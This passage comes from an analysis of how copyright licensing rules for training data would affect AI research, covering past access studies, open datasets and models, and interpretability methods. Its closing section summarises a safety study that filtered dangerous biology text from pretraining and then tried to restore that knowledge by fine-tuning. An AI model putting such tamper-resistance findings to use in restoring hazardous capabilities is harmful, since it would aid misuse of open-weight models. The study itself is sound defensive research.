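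The number of papers grew fastest among authors in poorer countries and at universities outside the world's top 50. Papers by newcomers to Landsat covered 3,982 places that nobody had studied with it before, compared with 1,965 for papers with at least one experienced Landsat author. Newcomers tended to study places near home. One Chinese team used the images to track a freshwater snail that spreads disease in Sichuan, a topic that Western scientists might have ignored. Unlike the finding that papers tripled, the evidence on new places and topics is descriptive and lacks a careful comparison group.

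The price cut and the permission to share came together, so the study can't show which mattered more. Nagaraj and colleagues suspect that sharing did. If they are right, a cheap training-data licence that forbids researchers to share their datasets would leave much of the harm in place. The United States made the images free online in 2008, and *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy* reports that downloads then rose substantially and that scientific and practical uses expanded rapidly.

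### What a price cut did for mathematicians and chemists

The closest historical parallel to copyright licensing comes from the Second World War. American researchers needed German science books, but the books were expensive. From 1942 the US government seized German-owned copyrights and sold American publishers six-month licences to reprint the books. When a licence ended, the government could license the same book to a rival, which kept prices down. The price of a handbook of biological methods fell from $128 to $84.50, and the average price fell by 25 percent.

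*Effects of Copyrights on Science* (Biasi and Moser, 2018) studied 334 of these books, 274 in chemistry and 60 in mathematics. It compared citations to the books by authors writing in English, most of them in the United States, with citations by authors writing in other languages. Because American science was growing quickly anyway, it also used Swiss books in the same fields as a control group. Switzerland was neutral, so the U.S. government couldn't seize its copyrights. With both comparisons combined, English-language citations to the reprinted books rose by 67 percent. The American Economic Association's *Increasing access to knowledge* (2021) puts the increase at about one extra citation per book every five years.

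In a brief for the Cato Institute, the two economists estimate that every 10 percent cut in a book's price brought 46 percent more citations. Scaling that up in proportion to the average price cut implies that citations more than doubled, but the economists found an overall increase of only 67 percent, so the estimate is at best a rough guide to the effect of other price cuts.

By 1956 both rich and poor libraries held the cheaper, reprinted books, while the Swiss books remained concentrated at Yale and Chicago. Scientists within 25 miles of a library with a reprinted book began to cite that book more than scientists further away did. Libraries chose which books to buy, so this pattern can't prove cause and effect, but it supports Biasi and Moser's conclusion in the published version that the extra research came from lower access costs for scientists at less affluent institutions.

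The price cuts helped mathematicians considerably more than chemists. A mathematician can use a new book with only pen and paper, but a chemist also needs a laboratory. Pretraining experiments are like chemistry in this respect, because a group without chips can't do much with free text. Searching an existing dataset for test questions or dangerous material takes less equipment, so a change in the price of data would probably affect that work more.

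The wartime programme was also rather like a statutory licence. The German owners couldn't refuse, and J.W. Edwards, one of the main publishers, paid considerable royalties to the US government for their benefit. Research grew even though the books still cost money. Biasi and Moser point out that lower prices or subsidies can encourage research while leaving publishers a reason to publish, which free access may not. They argue against high prices for existing work but not against copyright itself, and cite evidence from Italian opera that basic copyright protection led composers to write more and better works.

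### One owner or millions

In each of these cases, a single company or agency could set the terms for all the material. A scientist who couldn't use Celera's sequence of a gene, for example, had no other source for it until the public project caught up. Training data, by contrast, comes from millions of owners, and much of it is replaceable. A model can learn English grammar from one newspaper as well as from another, so a refusal by one publisher should do less damage than Celera's terms did.

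Negotiation, however, is a much bigger problem with training data. The NIH needed only two agreements to open access to DuPont's mice, but no agency could sign for every website. For these reasons it would be a mistake to apply Williams's 20 to 30 percent, or any other figure above, to language models. The finding most likely to carry over is that newcomers and poorly funded researchers gain most when access becomes cheaper. Even that finding comes mainly from cases where access improved. Researchers who lose access may keep their old copies and skills, so the damage from closing a dataset could take longer to appear.

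*Copyright's impact on data mining in academic research* (Handke, Guibault and Vallbé, 2021) avoids the problem of the single owner by studying copyright law in 42 large economies. It measured the share of each country's research articles that concerned data mining between 1993 and 2014. A preliminary version, *Is Europe Falling Behind in Data Mining?*, explains that the study classified countries by whether academics with lawful access to a work also needed the owner's consent to mine it. They needed consent in most of Europe but probably not in the United States, and Japan and Britain changed their laws during the period to allow mining without it.

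Data mining made up a significantly smaller share of research in countries that required consent. Among those countries, it was less common where the rule of law was stronger. This fits the idea that consent rules hold back research mainly where people obey them, and that researchers elsewhere mine without asking. Handke and colleagues note that the EU required consent at the time. It has since adopted its research exception.

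Of these studies, this one has the most relevant subject, but it is weaker evidence of cause. A government that relaxes copyright for data mining may also support computing in other ways, and its researchers may have more money and better equipment for it. The study also searched for the phrase "data mining", which would miss people who did the same work under another name. And mining a few thousand journal articles is a much smaller job than assembling trillions of tokens.

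### Twitter and Reddit end free access

Social media companies have recently moved in the opposite direction. Starting in 2021, Twitter (now X) let approved academics search its full archive and collect 10 million posts a month for free. In early 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, it announced that it would end free access. A $100 monthly plan let researchers read only 10,000 posts, and large-scale access reportedly started at $42,000 a month, or $504,000 a year. That is more than three times the computing bill for the 7-billion-parameter university model discussed earlier.

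The Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 researchers for the news agency Reuters in September 2023. The researchers reported that 30 projects had been cancelled, 47 had stalled, 27 had moved to other platforms and 47 were continuing. The survey is useful for seeing how researchers responded, but it can't show what share of all Twitter research stopped, because people whose projects had suffered had more reason to answer.

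In a broader count, *RIP Twitter API* (Ryan Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2024) found 27,453 studies based on Twitter data since 2006. The annual number rose every year until 2023, when it fell by 13 percent. The count has no comparison group, so the fall may reflect fading interest in Twitter. But many of the 2023 papers must have used data collected before the API change, so the first year's figures probably understate its effect.

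European law has since restored some access. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to let qualifying researchers collect public data, but only to study certain risks to society. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. The fine shows that a research tier can exist in law for years before researchers can rely on it.

Reddit's data restrictions affected AI researchers more directly. Pushshift, a volunteer-run archive, had collected nearly all public Reddit posts since 2015, and academics downloaded them in bulk. Reddit cut off Pushshift in May 2023, as it prepared to charge AI companies for the same posts. Reddit soon restored the service, but only for the volunteer moderators of its forums. It said non-commercial researchers could still use its own interface for free, and it later opened a programme for academics,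 who must apply and accept its conditions.

Many researchers kept using the old Pushshift files, which still circulate. Dolma, the open dataset behind the first OLMo models, contains Reddit posts up to March 2023. Existing copies reduced the harm to research on older posts, though this depended on people continuing to share files after Reddit closed the source.

Someone who studies how rumours spread on Twitter needs data from Twitter, but a model developer can replace tweets with other text. Both closures therefore probably exaggerate how much losing one source would affect training. They are better evidence about the effects of pricing. When the companies set prices for commercial customers, academics lost access first and got a partial replacement later, if at all.

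### Why blocks on AI companies also stop nonprofit crawlers

Website owners can restrict crawlers without charging anyone, usually through robots.txt, a public file that lists the pages particular crawlers shouldn't collect. Crawlers can ignore the file, but reputable ones obey it.

In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, traced changes in the robots.txt files of 14,000 web domains that supply three widely used open training datasets. One of these datasets, C4, is a cleaned set of web pages that Google researchers assembled from a 2019 crawl. In the year to April 2024, robots.txt files put at least 5 percent of all tokens in C4 off limits, and at least 28 percent of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 percent of C4. These terms are written for human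 readers and often contradict the robots.txt file on the same site.

These figures describe what a new crawl would have to leave out. Existing copies of C4 still contain the text, and researchers can still download them. The loss is greatest for recent text and well-edited sites, because their owners have the most reason to update their files.

Restrictions kept growing after the audit, at least among news publishers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn et al., 2025) found that the share of reputable news sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23 percent in September 2023 to nearly 60 percent in May 2025. Only about 9 percent of misinformation sites did so. A researcher who respects these requests will therefore collect a worse sample of the news than one who ignores them. In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers, so many sites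 now restrict crawling without their owners having to edit a file.

Most of these owners are trying to stop AI companies, but robots.txt identifies crawlers by name and can't control how the text is used afterwards. Linguists, other academics and companies that train language models all use the free web archives of the nonprofit Common Crawl. If a publisher blocks OpenAI's crawler but admits Common Crawl's, OpenAI can still get the same page from those archives. Publishers therefore have good reason to block both, and Cloudflare's ready-made robots.txt file lists Common Crawl's crawler alongside those of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

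In August 2025 Reddit stopped the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that preserves old web pages, from saving most Reddit pages. Reddit's stated reason was that AI companies had been collecting its posts from the archive. A large developer that loses access this way can buy a licence from Reddit, but a small research group that relied on the public archive usually can't.

Researchers can still repeat experiments on older crawls, and text from 2019 is as good as text from this year for many questions about how models learn. Older text is much less useful for finding out whether a test appeared in a new model's training data, or how recent web pages, many of them written by other models, change what the new model learns.

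## Could outsiders still train and publish fully open models?

Publishing a fully open model includes sharing its training data, which requires permission to redistribute the text. Most of the exceptions and licences described so far allow only training. Some groups avoid the problem by training only on text that anyone may share. Others use web text but leave out sites that object. Their results are the best available measure of what outsiders could still build under a licence requirement.

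### Why replication needs permission to share

*Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) defines full openness with a diagram. Each point is an artifact, such as a dataset or a set of weights, and each arrow is a computation, such as the training run that turns the dataset into the weights. A model is fully open if every point and arrow leading to it is public. Another group checks the model by rerunning each step, starting from the published text.

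One private dataset is enough to prevent a model from being fully open. Suppose a laboratory pays $10,000 for a newspaper archive, trains a small model on it and publishes everything except the archive, because the licence bans redistribution. If a second laboratory uses other newspapers and gets a different result, it can't tell whether the first one made a mistake or the archive was unusual. It could buy the archive, but only if the newspaper still sells the same version and agrees to sell it to them.

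Each additional owner makes it harder for a second laboratory to license the same dataset. If a dataset has twenty licensed sources, and each owner would license a second laboratory with probability 0.9, the chance of getting all twenty is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. The 0.9 is illustrative, and real owners' decisions aren't independent. Lower fees wouldn't remove the problem. The first laboratory may also be unable to repeat its experiment once a licence expires.

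The Dutch government funds GPT-NL, a language model whose developers set out to get permission for all their training text (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, 2026). They have published 36 billion tokens of Dutch, along with English, German, Danish and computer code. About 25 billion more Dutch tokens came from agreements with a consortium of news publishers and other partners. The project will release only descriptions of that text, so outsiders can't get about two fifths of the Dutch data. The published part contains little recent information, and its largest Dutch source is municipal council documents. A university could train a useful model on the published text but couldn't rebuild GPT-NL.

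Rightsholders sometimes license text for academic training. For example, the Yiddish Book Center licensed its digital library for a Yiddish research model, according to *MameLoshnLM* (2026). But unless such a licence also covers sharing the text, the next group has to negotiate its own.

The terms on training data can also discourage developers from releasing weights. *Enemray* (2026) describes a model for Hassaniya, a dialect of Arabic. Its developers won't release it, because some of its fine-tuning data is for non-commercial use only and some has no stated licence. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes two versions of a model, a private one fine-tuned on 2,657 articles and a public one fine-tuned on the 1,431 whose licences clearly allowed any use. The developers of Agaram, a Tamil model, did release it under a licence that allows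 commercial use, although one of their datasets drew on non-commercial material. In *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), they argue that a model is not a copy or adaptation of its training data, but concede that the law hasn't settled this.

### The Pile and Books3

At the end of 2020, EleutherAI released the Pile, about 825 gigabytes of mostly English text from 22 sources, including scientific papers, patents, code, Wikipedia and books. OpenAI had described GPT-3's training data only in outline, so the Pile gave outsiders their first good chance to study a large model alongside the text it was trained on.

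EleutherAI trained several models on the Pile, including GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, and in 2023 it released the Pythia models specifically for research on training. They range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained them all on the Pile's text in the same order and published 154 checkpoints for each. A researcher can therefore work out which passages a model had processed by any checkpoint, and whether a larger model learned from them sooner.

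Books3 made up about an eighth of the Pile's training mixture. Books contain long, coherent passages, which are rare on the web, and Shawn Presser wanted independent developers to have the kind of collection he believed OpenAI already had. After the Danish complaint of August 2023 led to the removal of Books3, the Pile's official download disappeared too. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss of the download to takedown notices under American copyright law. EleutherAI then helped build the Common Pile, which *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) presents as the Pile's successor.

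Research on Pythia continued after the takedown because many people had already downloaded the data. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (November 2026) used a Pythia model and a copy of the Pile that a third party had uploaded. A researcher whose university forbids the use of pirated books can instead use unofficial versions of the Pile that leave out Books3 and other disputed parts, but training on them doesn't exactly replicate Pythia. If the new model behaves differently, the missing text could be the reason.

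The takedown had much less effect on companies that kept their datasets private. Meta trained its first three generations of Llama models on Books3, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). It released Llama 3 in April 2024, eight months after the takedown. Meta had never offered its training data for download, so rightsholders had no public dataset to remove, although some sued. A rule against sharing copies is therefore easiest to enforce against groups that publish their training data so others can check their work.

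### The leading fully open models depend on web text

The Allen Institute's OLMo series has since become one of the main resources for studying training. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 because it appeared to be the best model under 10 billion parameters with enough checkpoints to follow its training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes OLMo 2's successor, which comes in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The institute released all of its data, code and checkpoints, so researchers can trace the model's written reasoning back to its training text.

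Other groups have followed. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model trained on AMD chips and released with checkpoints from every major stage. The model uses only 2.8 billion of its parameters for each token, so it takes less computation to run. The largest example here is Apertus, which Swiss public institutions built on a national supercomputer. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens.

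Most of these projects depend on unlicensed text. Olmo 3 and Apertus both draw most of their pretraining text from Common Crawl. The best-known open collections of web text, such as Dolma and FineWeb, carry an open licence, but Kandpal and colleagues point out that it covers only the collection. The copyright in each page still belongs to its author. Lin and colleagues stop tracing their sources at widely used datasets, because tracing the text back to everyone who wrote it would be impractical. "Fully open" therefore describes what the developer publishes, and a fully open model may have been trained on millions of pages whose authors never agreed to it.

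Without a research exception, a strict opt-in rule would make it unlawful to train this kind of model. An exception that covered only copying would let the Allen Institute train the next OLMo but not publish its training text. Researchers would then get something closer to an open-weight model with a good description of its data.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle for modest models. Lin and colleagues at the University of Waterloo ran most of their experiments on a handful of GPUs. They trained models from scratch to rank search results by relevance, and these models were competitive with ones built on companies' open-weight models. They could do this partly because someone else had already assembled the pretraining text and put it online.

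### What openly licensed text can do

The Common Pile is the most thorough attempt to replace web text. It contains only works in the public domain or under licences that let anyone use, change and share them for any purpose, so it excludes works whose licences ban commercial use or adaptations. Kandpal and colleagues collected 7.6 terabytes from 30 sources, including scientific papers, court decisions, parliamentary debates, Wikipedia and old books.

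The collection is less varied than its size suggests. Computer code makes up 63 percent of the raw data and patents another 13 percent. Filtering and removing duplicates reduced the total to 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens. Kandpal and colleagues reached a trillion tokens by repeating many of the better sources six times, while using only a quarter of the patents.

They used this mixture to train Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model, and compared it with models of the same size that companies and other groups had trained on a trillion tokens of mostly unlicensed text. The table shows some of the scores, in percent. Qwen3, a much stronger recent model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

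| Test | Subject | Comma | Llama 1 | MPT | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 52.8 | 44.5 | 46.5 | 57.2 |
| MMLU | Academic and professional exams | 42.4 | 34.8 | 30.2 | 77.0 |
| HumanEval | Short programs, ten attempts each | 36.5 | 19.9 | 27.3 | 94.5 |
| HellaSwag | Everyday situations | 62.6 | 76.2 | 77.6 | 77.0 |
| PIQA | Practical tasks | 70.8 | 77.2 | 77.3 | 78.2 |
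| Average of all eleven tests | | 54.7 | 53.4 | 54.3 | 71.3 |

Comma matched the older models on average, but did better on science, exams and programming and much worse on everyday situations. Kandpal and colleagues think the Common Pile has too few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sport. People who write such pages rarely attach an open licence, so a longer search might not find many more.

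Kandpal and colleagues trained a second version on 2 trillion tokens, as many as in the university example costed earlier at about $146,000. It averaged 57.4 percent, between Llama 2 at 55.8 and an early DeepSeek model at 58.8. The training run went through the same mixture twice, so some sources were repeated up to 16 times. The researchers expect a mixture designed for the longer run to do better.

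The comparison with Qwen3 doesn't show how much of its lead comes from unlicensed text, because Qwen3 also trained on 36 times as many tokens as the first Comma model. But a licence requirement would limit how much text developers could use, as well as which text. A developer with only the filtered Common Pile would have to repeat it about 78 times to reach 36 trillion tokens, and extra repetitions eventually improve a model very little.

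Kandpal and colleagues also ran a fairer test of the text itself, training identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens each and changing only the dataset. FineWeb came first with an average of 43.7 percent, followed by the filtered Common Pile at 40.8, the original Pile at 39.6 and Common Corpus, another open collection, at 37.6. Most of FineWeb's lead came from tests of everyday situations and practical tasks. The Common Pile was slightly ahead on MMLU, by 29.5 to 29.1, but guessing would score 25, so this is weak evidence about academic knowledge. The result is encouraging for researchers who need a shareable substitute for the Pile, because the filtered Common Pile beat it on five of the seven tests.

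Common Corpus contains around 2 trillion tokens but much less English than the Common Pile, so English tests probably undervalue it. Its coverage of other languages is uneven, though. Van Oort and colleagues found about 8 billion Dutch tokens in it, mostly from text about 140 years old. The text in Harvard's Institutional Books, released in 2025, is also old, so a model could learn a great deal of history and literature from it but very little about life since the books were written. The collection contains nearly a million public-domain volumes and about 242 billion tokens, roughly half as many as the filtered Common Pile.

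The supply of open text is growing. About half of the Common Pile's text from sources with reliable dates has appeared since 2020. Other researchers have begun to build on the Common Pile. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model that outscored other models of similar size trained on permissively licensed text. Its developers needed no new agreement with the owners of the Common Pile's 30 sources, because the existing licences allowed reuse.

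### What honouring opt-outs costs

An opt-out rule leaves developers with far more web text than an opt-in rule. Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for openly licensed pages and, after checking and filtering, kept about 15 billion tokens. The first stage of Apertus's training drew on a pool of about 4.8 trillion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, even after sites that had opted out were removed.

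In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, mainly at the Swiss university EPFL, measured how respecting those opt-outs affects a model's performance. They dropped every document in FineWeb-Edu whose website blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, even if the site had allowed crawling when Common Crawl collected the page. This removed 8 percent of the tokens. They then trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, one using the filtered text and the other using the full dataset.

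Across ten tests of general knowledge and language, the filtered model averaged 42.8 percent and the model trained on the full dataset averaged 42.5 percent. Without WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, the filtered model trailed by 0.3 points. Both differences are too small to mean much. On more specific tests of factual knowledge, though, the filtered model was worse at using facts from tables and lists and at resisting false statements designed to mislead it.

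Fan and colleagues next removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out. This removed another 4 percent of the tokens and barely changed the general scores. One reason is that other sites republish the news. In the full dataset, 0.354 percent of documents shared a long passage with a *New York Times* page, and in the first filtered version 0.267 percent still did. A robots.txt file applies only to the site that posts it, but copyright also covers copies of an article on other sites. Developers who strictly obeyed a licence requirement would therefore have to remove more text than Fan and colleagues did.

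The results differed in specialised fields. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion filtered tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, either with or without blocked text from one field. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Test | Blocked text added | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (medical research) | Medical | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Pinocchio (health and science claims) | Medical | 44.5 | 46.9 |
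| SciQ (school and college science) | Maths and science | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Reuters-QA (news) | News | 65.1 | 64.6 |
| Pinocchio (facts that change over time) | News | 52.8 | 54.1 |

Fan and colleagues found a consistent benefit only from medical text. The benefit is small, since adding maths and science text also raised the score on health and science claims by 1.1 points, a rise that may be chance. In an earlier version of the experiment, with a model trained on only 90 billion tokens, medical text made no clear difference. Losing medical text may therefore matter more as models train for longer, but all these models had 1.5 billion parameters, and Fan and colleagues leave open whether larger ones would show the same gap.

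Apertus applied the same approach to a much larger model. Hernández-Cano and colleagues checked the robots.txt files of the million largest English-language domains and the million largest in other languages, and removed older pages from sites that now blocked AI crawlers. They estimate that this removed 8 percent of English tokens and 4 percent of tokens in other languages. They treated a site's text as usable if they couldn't find its robots.txt file.

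On tests of general language understanding, the larger Apertus model averaged 67.5 percent, about the same as Meta's Llama 3.1 at the same size (67.3) and slightly below Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B (69.8). On MMLU it scored 65.2, well below Llama's 75.9 and Qwen's 83.3. The opt-outs are unlikely to explain most of that gap, because they removed so little text. About 40 percent of Apertus's pretraining text was also in languages other than English, and the three models differ in many other ways. Apertus shows that a public institution can train a large model while honouring opt-outs, but measuring how much the opt-outs affected its scores would require training a matched model with the removed text included.

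The measured effect of respecting opt-outs may grow as more sites opt out. The Data Provenance Initiative's audit found that opt-outs were more common among the sites most valuable to developers, and smaller sites could follow. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites an estimate that website software and search-optimisation tools generate at least a tenth of all robots.txt files, so a change to a popular product's default settings could opt out many small sites at once.

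Honouring opt-outs doesn't settle who may share the text. Hernández-Cano and colleagues publish scripts that rebuild most of their pretraining data from FineWeb and similar collections, which other organisations host. If those collections went offline, as the Pile did, the scripts could no longer rebuild the data.

### What these models can stand in for

Open models are most useful for studying how training works. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) examines whether models acquire skills in a similar order. It uses about twenty checkpoints each from Amber, Crystal, and several OLMo and Pythia models. Amber learned mainly from ordinary language, while Crystal's training text contained much more code, so a pattern that appears in both is less likely to depend on a particular dataset. Comma's checkpoints are also public, so such studies could include it as another comparison.

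Openly licensed text can also replace copyrighted text in research on memorisation, because a book's legal status makes no difference to how a model learns it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues added passages from old books to Apertus's training data, repeating them between 1 and 128 times, and tested whether the model could recite them. To test a way of preventing recitation, they left about 2 percent of the tokens out of the training objective, so that the model was never trained to predict a passage in full. This largely worked, even for passages repeated 128 times. Since the books are in the public domain, anyone can download the passages and repeat the test.

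For some experiments, a restricted dataset is better than the web. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes small models trained from scratch on 3.1 billion words of Polish published before 1918. The release includes the text of 294,369 documents and a table listing the rights basis for each. Researchers can be fairly sure that this text contains nothing about later discoveries, so they can use it to test whether a model can work something out without having read the answer.

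None of these models is a good substitute for a frontier model when the research question depends on what the frontier model was trained on. The Common Pile contains many patents and court decisions but little personal writing. A model trained on it may have less to draw on when it flatters a user, argues about politics or plays a fictional character. The HellaSwag scores show that its training text leaves gaps in everyday knowledge, but they don't measure these behaviours. Comma is also far smaller than the leading models and has not gone through the extensive post-training that turns them into chatbots.

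Researchers can still learn from the comparison if they treat positive and negative results differently. If a model trained on openly licensed text shows a behaviour, unlicensed text isn't necessary to produce it. If the model doesn't show it, the cause could be the missing text, the smaller size or the lack of post-training. To find out which, somebody would have to train a second model on unlicensed text. They would also have to share that text so that others could check the result.

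### Wrong labels and text written by other models

A dataset of openly licensed text depends on accurate licence labels. People often repost copyrighted work under a licence they have no right to give, a practice called licence laundering. Kandpal and colleagues left out several popular sources for this reason, including OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic papers, and YouTube Commons, a collection of video transcripts. They instead chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and checked the thousand largest websites in their web data, though they still expect some mistakes.

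Software can easily misread a licence. For example, van Oort and colleagues note that a notice at the bottom of a page may cover only the site's icons. They began with about 2.8 billion Dutch tokens from pages with a Creative Commons notice, and strict checks left 37 million words. They probably discarded some usable text, because they manually checked only the larger sites. Mistakes also spread from one dataset to the next. Agaram's developers used a Tamil dataset labelled as allowing commercial use, but it was derived from an English dataset that doesn't allow it.

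Careful teams also disagree about what counts as clean data. Van Oort and colleagues used filtered text from OpenAlex and translated transcripts from YouTube Commons, both of which the Common Pile's developers had rejected. But they excluded Wikipedia, because its licence requires adaptations to carry the same terms and a court might decide that a model is an adaptation. Comma's training mixture includes Wikipedia and its sister sites six times. If a court ruled that models are adaptations, Comma's developers could easily delete Wikipedia from the dataset, but they would have to retrain the model from scratch.

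Text written by other models is another difficulty, because those models usually learned from unlicensed works. Kandpal and colleagues excluded such text from the Common Pile as far as they could. Van Oort and colleagues allowed some of it, including short passages that Microsoft's Phi-4 model had rewritten from an open database of facts. They reasoned that the facts came from a lawful source, but Microsoft hasn't published all of Phi-4's training data. Apertus's developers similarly relied on Qwen3, whose training data is also unpublished, to score Apertus's answers on controversial subjects during post-training.

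The companies' own terms can also restrict this practice. Tan and colleagues note that OpenAI forbids developers to use its models' output to build competing models. Agaram's developers let the leading companies' models write users' questions for its training conversations, but not the answers. An audit still found two places where prohibited text had entered the data.

Lawmakers would have to decide how a licence requirement treats text generated by models trained on unlicensed works. If it covered all such text, parts of GPT-NL and possibly Apertus would violate it, despite their developers' efforts to comply. If it exempted such text, a developer could have a model paraphrase an article and then train on the paraphrase without paying the author.

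## What would interpretability research lose?

Interpretability researchers usually treat a trained model as static and ask what its parts represent or do, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. For that they need the model's weights and some text to run through it. To find out why a model came to behave as it does, they also need its training data, its checkpoints or a new training run. A licence requirement without a research exception would still allow most studies of finished models, but it would make many studies of how models learn unlawful or unaffordable. It could also reduce the supply of new weights, which nearly the whole field depends on.

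### What each method needs

| Method | Typical question | What the researcher needs | Copyrighted text the researcher has to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing and steering | Does the model recognise a harmful request? | Weights and a few hundred passages | None, if the researcher writes the passages |
| Feature-finding | Which concepts does the model use? | Weights and up to billions of tokens | Some, though open text can often replace it |
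| Comparing checkpoints | When did an ability appear? | Checkpoints and test questions | Little |
| Tracing | Which training texts match this answer? | The full training data | All of it |
| Retraining | Would the model lack this ability without certain texts? | The training data and many chips | All of it |

As a model reads, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about the text from these numbers, such as whether a statement is true. Researchers can also look for a direction in the activations that corresponds to a trait. To find one for flattery, they run flattering and frank answers through the model, average the activations h for each group, and subtract:

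v = mean(h, flattering) − mean(h, frank)

Researchers then add a multiple of the direction v to the model's activations while it writes, which is called steering. If the model flatters more, the direction affects its behaviour, though Barez and colleagues warn that this doesn't explain the whole mechanism.

In 2025, a team that included Anthropic researchers automated this procedure for traits such as flattery and malice. They tested it on open-weight models from Alibaba (7 billion parameters) and Meta (8 billion). The team reported that changes in a model's personality during fine-tuning correlated strongly with movement along these directions. A licence requirement would not have prevented the study, because a language model wrote the contrasting prompts and the weights were already online.

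Finding features takes more text. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to describe the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a list of many thousands. Training one can take billions of tokens, so a broadly worded licence requirement might cover it. The Common Pile is large enough to replace the web text researchers normally use, but a sparse autoencoder trained on it may miss features that its text rarely activates, such as those for personal writing.

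### Tracing an answer to its training data

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool, built at the Allen Institute for AI and three American universities, that compares an OLMo model's answer with all of the model's training data. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, that data contains 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens.

The tool looks for passages in the answer that also appear word for word in the training data. Scanning trillions of tokens for each passage would take far too long, so the developers first sorted every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it. The tool can then find a phrase by repeatedly halving the part left to search. Searching 4.4 trillion positions this way takes about 42 steps.

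Many matches are common phrases, so the tool multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each matching passage and keeps the passages with the lowest products, which are usually long or unusual. For a 458-token answer, it keeps up to 23 passages and retrieves up to ten documents for each. In a test on 98 conversations with answers of about that length, the search averaged 4.46 seconds.

In one example, OLMo correctly solved a math competition problem. The tool found that one step, calculating that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, appeared word for word in the post-training data. A researcher who saw only the weights might have concluded that the model had done the calculation itself.

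A match in OLMoTrace doesn't show that the document caused the answer, as Liu and colleagues stress. The tool also misses rewritten text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did much worse than the tracing method it introduces on passages of code longer than 15 tokens with changed variable names.

Some methods come closer to measuring cause. One of them, TracIn, uses gradients, which show how each weight would have to change for the model to predict a text better. It compares the gradients for a training example z and a test example z′ at several checkpoints:

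influence(z, z′) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇ℓ(θₖ, z) · ∇ℓ(θₖ, z′)

Here θₖ stands for the weights at checkpoint k, ℓ for the prediction error and ηₖ for the size of the training steps there. If the two gradients point the same way, training on z also improves the prediction of z′. The separate terms for each checkpoint show when in training z mattered most. TracIn requires both the training text and the checkpoints. Liu and colleagues consider a related method too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens, so they use exact matches instead.

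The Allen Institute couldn't have built OLMoTrace for these models under a strict opt-in rule with no research exception. An exception for copying alone might have allowed the sorted index, but probably not the public website, which shows users passages of up to 500 tokens from the matching documents. The core software is open source and would work just as well on Comma and the Common Pile, so outsiders could still use the method, but on fewer and weaker models. A company that had licensed its training data could still trace its own models' answers internally.

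### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Barez and colleagues say that researchers seldom retrain a model on altered data at a realistic scale because it costs so much. Their main example is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It tested whether removing text about dangerous biology before pretraining would make open-weight models safer.

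They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Most of the text came from DCLM, a collection of English web pages. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 scientific terms, which was about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. The filtered models had the same design as the unfiltered one.

The researchers then tested the models on questions about viruses, genetic engineering and similar topics, a fairly harmless proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would score 25 percent. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the unfiltered model scored 36.3 percent and the strictly filtered model 24.4 percent. On four tests of general ability, the unfiltered model averaged 56.1 percent and the strictly filtered model 55.5 percent.

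Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so the researchers also tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, which took about 17 hours on two chips. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models that had learned the material and then been trained to suppress it. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt, and O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering works as well against general tendencies such as rudeness.

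This study would almost certainly have been impossible if the researchers had needed permission for every document. The main pretraining dataset had about 410 million documents, and the computing contract for all the pretraining runs came to $476,000. At one cent a document, the text would have cost $4.1 million, nearly nine times as much as the computing. Even at 0.12 cents a document, it would have cost about as much as the computing, not counting the expense of finding the owners.

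Britain's research exception would probably have allowed the training if it had taken place there and the project had counted as purely non-commercial. In that case, though, the researchers could not have published their training data. They did publish it, except for the dangerous documents they had filtered out.

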